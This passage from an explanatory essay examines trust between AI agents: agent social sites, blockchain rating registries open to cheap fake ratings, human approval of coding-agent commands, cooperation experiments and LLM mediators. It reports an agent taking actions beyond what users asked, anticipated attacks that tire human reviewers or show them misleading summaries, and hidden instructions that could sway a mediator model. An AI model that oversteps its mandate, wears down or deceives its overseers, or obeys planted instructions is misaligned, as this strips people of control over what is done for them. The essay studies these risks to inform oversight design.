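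The agents also did little that could build trust. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and found that 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Agents could not use votes to decide whom to believe, since 97.3% of comments had no upvotes and only 1,084 had a downvote. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human communities. Both findings can be true, because a site's overall patterns can look human even if its members rarely answer each other.

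### Ratings for strangers

Companies that have never dealt with each other need some way to look up an unfamiliar agent. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live in January 2026, keeps such records on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. It has three registries:

- **The identity registry** gives each agent a number and links it to a wallet. Signatures show who controls the wallet. An owner can sell the identity, and the ratings go with it.
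- **The reputation registry** stores ratings from other users. Reviewers can withdraw a rating but can't delete it.
- **The validation registry** is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, including checks by validators who put down a deposit.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied every identity and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3–15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and a working service. The ratings were worse:

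| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still rate them from a second wallet. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and Alder's agent deals only with agents that average at least 90. If Birch's agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, Birch needs *n*(90 − *m*)/10 perfect ratings to raise the average to 90. If the agent has four ratings averaging 80, Birch needs four fake ratings. The median agent in the study needed one fake rating.

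The registry doesn't enforce a rating scale, so one sufficiently negative number could reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to 0, despite its 1,552 ratings. Such an attack costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same original source. Unrelated people can share a source, so some of the flagged reviewers may be innocent, but the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels. Requiring proof of payment for ratings would help less than it seems, because Birch could pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the fee. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes instead to limit how much money a buyer's agent can risk based on a score, since the registry sets no limit.

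The three cases divide the work of a mediator differently:

| | Anthropic's market | Moltbook | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who vouches for identity?** | The employer | The owner | Nobody; a signature shows only who controls the wallet |
| **Who holds the money?** | Anthropic, which settled up at the end | Nobody; taking part involves no payment | Nobody; buyers pay the agent's wallet |
| **Who settles disputes?** | No outside body; the traders met in person | Nobody reliably | Nobody; agents can post a reply to a rating |
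| **Who can stop a deal?** | No person, once trading began | The platform can limit posts | The buyer, before paying |

### Carrying and interpreting messages

A human mediator may carry messages between agents, interpret them, vouch for the sender, approve a deal or enforce it. Carrying messages is the easiest of these jobs to automate. Anthropic's agents exchanged offers and counteroffers all week without help, and a human messenger would have slowed them down. Short delays reduced cooperation in Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment, but speed led to escalation in RAND's wargame. A slow messenger can therefore be useful in a crisis. A person can also hold back a threat that an agent sent in error.

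Interpreting ratings is harder to hand over to software. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings labelled "review" with a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that reads 4 out of 5 as 4 out of 100 will reject a good supplier. A registry could prevent this by requiring reviewers to state the scale. Software can apply that rule once someone has thought of it, but a person may notice a problem that nobody expected.

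Owners can also correct an agent that misunderstands what they want. In Anthropic's market, an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a purchase he could have prevented with a one-word answer.

### Vouching

Anthropic's employees had their employer to vouch for them, and anyone who cheated would have had to face a colleague. A person who vouches for someone can use knowledge that isn't in any record, and has a reputation to lose. But people tend to vouch for those they already know, which shuts out newcomers, and nobody can get to know thousands of agents. Moltbook asked for a person to confirm each agent, but this meant little because the same person could confirm dozens.

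*Scaling Trust* (February 2026), a programme thesis from the British government research agency ARIA, argues for replacing personal vouching with technology. ARIA wants agents to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". It argues that finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements cost so much that many useful deals never happen. Nobody drafts a contract over two pence worth of pollution, for example, but a delivery van's agent could pay residents' agents a small fee to use their street. ARIA also worries that if all agents deal through a few large platforms, those platforms will see everything and set the rules.

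The thesis relies on cryptography and secure hardware. Cryptography can prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, so Birch could prove that it can afford an order without showing its accounts. ARIA concedes that these methods are still impractical for many uses. Secure hardware, which protects a running program from tampering even by the computer's owner, is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA therefore suggests hardware for small deals and cryptography for deals large enough to justify the extra computing.

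ARIA argues that this work can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That is plausible when software can check everything that matters, such as whether a payment arrived. It is less plausible for Alder's tents, because a cryptographic proof can show that an inspector signed a report but not that the inspector looked at them. A person or a sensor still has to observe the tents, and the agents have to trust that observation.

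*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies another gap in existing standards. They let an agent reach a service, pay for it and look up a stranger's record, but none provides a way to allocate something that many agents want. ARIA is spending nearly £50 million on the programme and plans to open a test economy in early 2027, where agents will run small organisations while other teams try to attack them.

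### Approving

Of the jobs human mediators do, approval is the best measured, and people often do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters showed each tester one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

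Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than real owners. And a high catch rate doesn't show how many harmless commands the check blocks. But users of the product approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work too. They are more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on each action individually let through about 40% of these, a model that reviewed the actions let through about 46%, and people who had set rules beforehand let through 60%. The rules could say "allow", "ask" or "never", but people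 chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most of the unwanted actions in this group went through because people approved them when asked.

People did about as well as the model in Yan's experiment, perhaps because there were only 18 actions and they were judging what the owner wanted. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to spot a technical danger among dozens of routine prompts. Alder would therefore do better to ask a person rarely, about choices that depend on Alder's priorities, such as paying more for faster delivery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly favours sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

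Approval is also weaker when the other side is hostile. According to the same document, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Birch's agent could propose 60 trivial changes to a contract before the one that matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people who routinely approve an agent's work may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it.

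### Enforcing

Software can enforce an agreement if it controls the money and can check whether each side did its part. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA-funded project in which language-model agents negotiated contracts and turned them into programs on a blockchain. Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement but gives no figures for how often the contracts worked as intended. A program also enforces any mistakes in the contract. If the agents didn't specify what happens when a port closes, the program may take one side's deposit for a delay that side couldn't prevent.

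A judge or arbitrator can take such a delay into account, but using one costs more than many small deals are worth. Both also need rules to apply, and Anthropic points out that no legal framework yet exists for AI models that trade on people's behalf.

On Moltbook, the operator's enforcement worked much better than appeals to the agents. Limits on how often agents could post changed their behavior at once, while advice such as "upvote good posts" had no effect until the operator made it a step in the agents' checklist. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

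These cases don't show how much a human mediator changes the trust between two agents. Anthropic ran its market four times, but never with a person approving or settling deals. The permission experiments compared people with software, but each tested a single agent working for its owner. A direct test would give the same pairs of agents the same deals with and without a human mediator, and compare the broken promises, missed deals and delays.

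### A person as one of the parties

One of the two sides may also be a person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money, most of them against GPT-5.2. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

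| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | about 8 points lower |

The chat changed people's behavior much more than the model's. Without it, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98–100% of games, while people did so in 50–65%. With these payoffs, cooperating until the partner defects is better than always defecting if there is more than about a 27% chance that the partner follows the same rule. One conversation apparently convinced most people that the chance was higher than that.

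Anwar and Georgalos ran the games without chat in Birmingham and the other games against GPT-5.2 in Lancaster, so the measured effect of chat could partly reflect differences between the two groups of students. They consider this unlikely because the students were similar. The games between people also took place in Birmingham and had shorter chats, which makes the small gap between human and AI partners less certain.

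People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. When they could talk before every round, about 40% of them played as if they would cooperate with GPT-5.2 whatever it did, compared with 15% when playing another person. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so the experiment couldn't show whether these people would have kept cooperating with a partner that defected. If they would have, an agent whose owner told it to build trust and then defect could easily exploit them.

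Wang and colleagues found less goodwill when partners changed every round. Their 1,152 participants cooperated less with an agent that always kept its promises than with other people. Only a "fair" agent, which gave its own interests slightly more weight and occasionally broke a promise, received as much cooperation as people did. An agent that always cooperates gives a selfish stranger no reason to cooperate, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly copied its partner's last move and could retaliate in the next round.

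### A language model between human rivals

Language models could also mediate between people. Suppose two AI companies would both accept a pause in training if the other paused too, but neither wants to reveal how long a pause it could afford. One proposal is to run a language model as a mediator inside secure hardware:

1. Both companies inspect and approve the software and the model's instructions.
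2. Each sends its true position in encrypted form, including its conditions.
3. The model reports whether a deal is possible and on what minimum terms.
4. If there is no deal, the hardware erases everything, so neither side learns what the other would have accepted.

Cryptographic methods can already compare two secret numbers. A language model could also compare conditions written in ordinary prose, such as a pause that exempts safety research, and suggest compromises that neither side had considered.

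However, secrecy doesn't make the parties honest. Suppose Alder will pay up to $94 for a tent, a supplier will accept $86, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the limits they report. If both are honest, the price is $90. If Alder claims its limit is $88, the price falls to $87. But if the supplier also lies and claims $89, the mediator finds no deal, although both could have gained from one.

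A mediator that only answers yes or no removes the reward for misstating a limit to shift the price. But Alder could still submit lower and lower limits until the answer changed, which would reveal the supplier's limit of $86. The parties would have to cap the number of attempts.

The model might also favour one side's style of argument, or follow instructions a party hid in its submission. Secure hardware can prove which model is running but not that its judgement is fair. Several models could check one another, though they may share the same biases. The side with more bargaining power may prefer to negotiate without any model.

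Unlike the mediator in *CoopEval*, a model that mediates between two AI companies can't make their moves for them. It can recommend a fair agreement to pause, but it can't stop either company from training in secret, so the companies would still need inspections.
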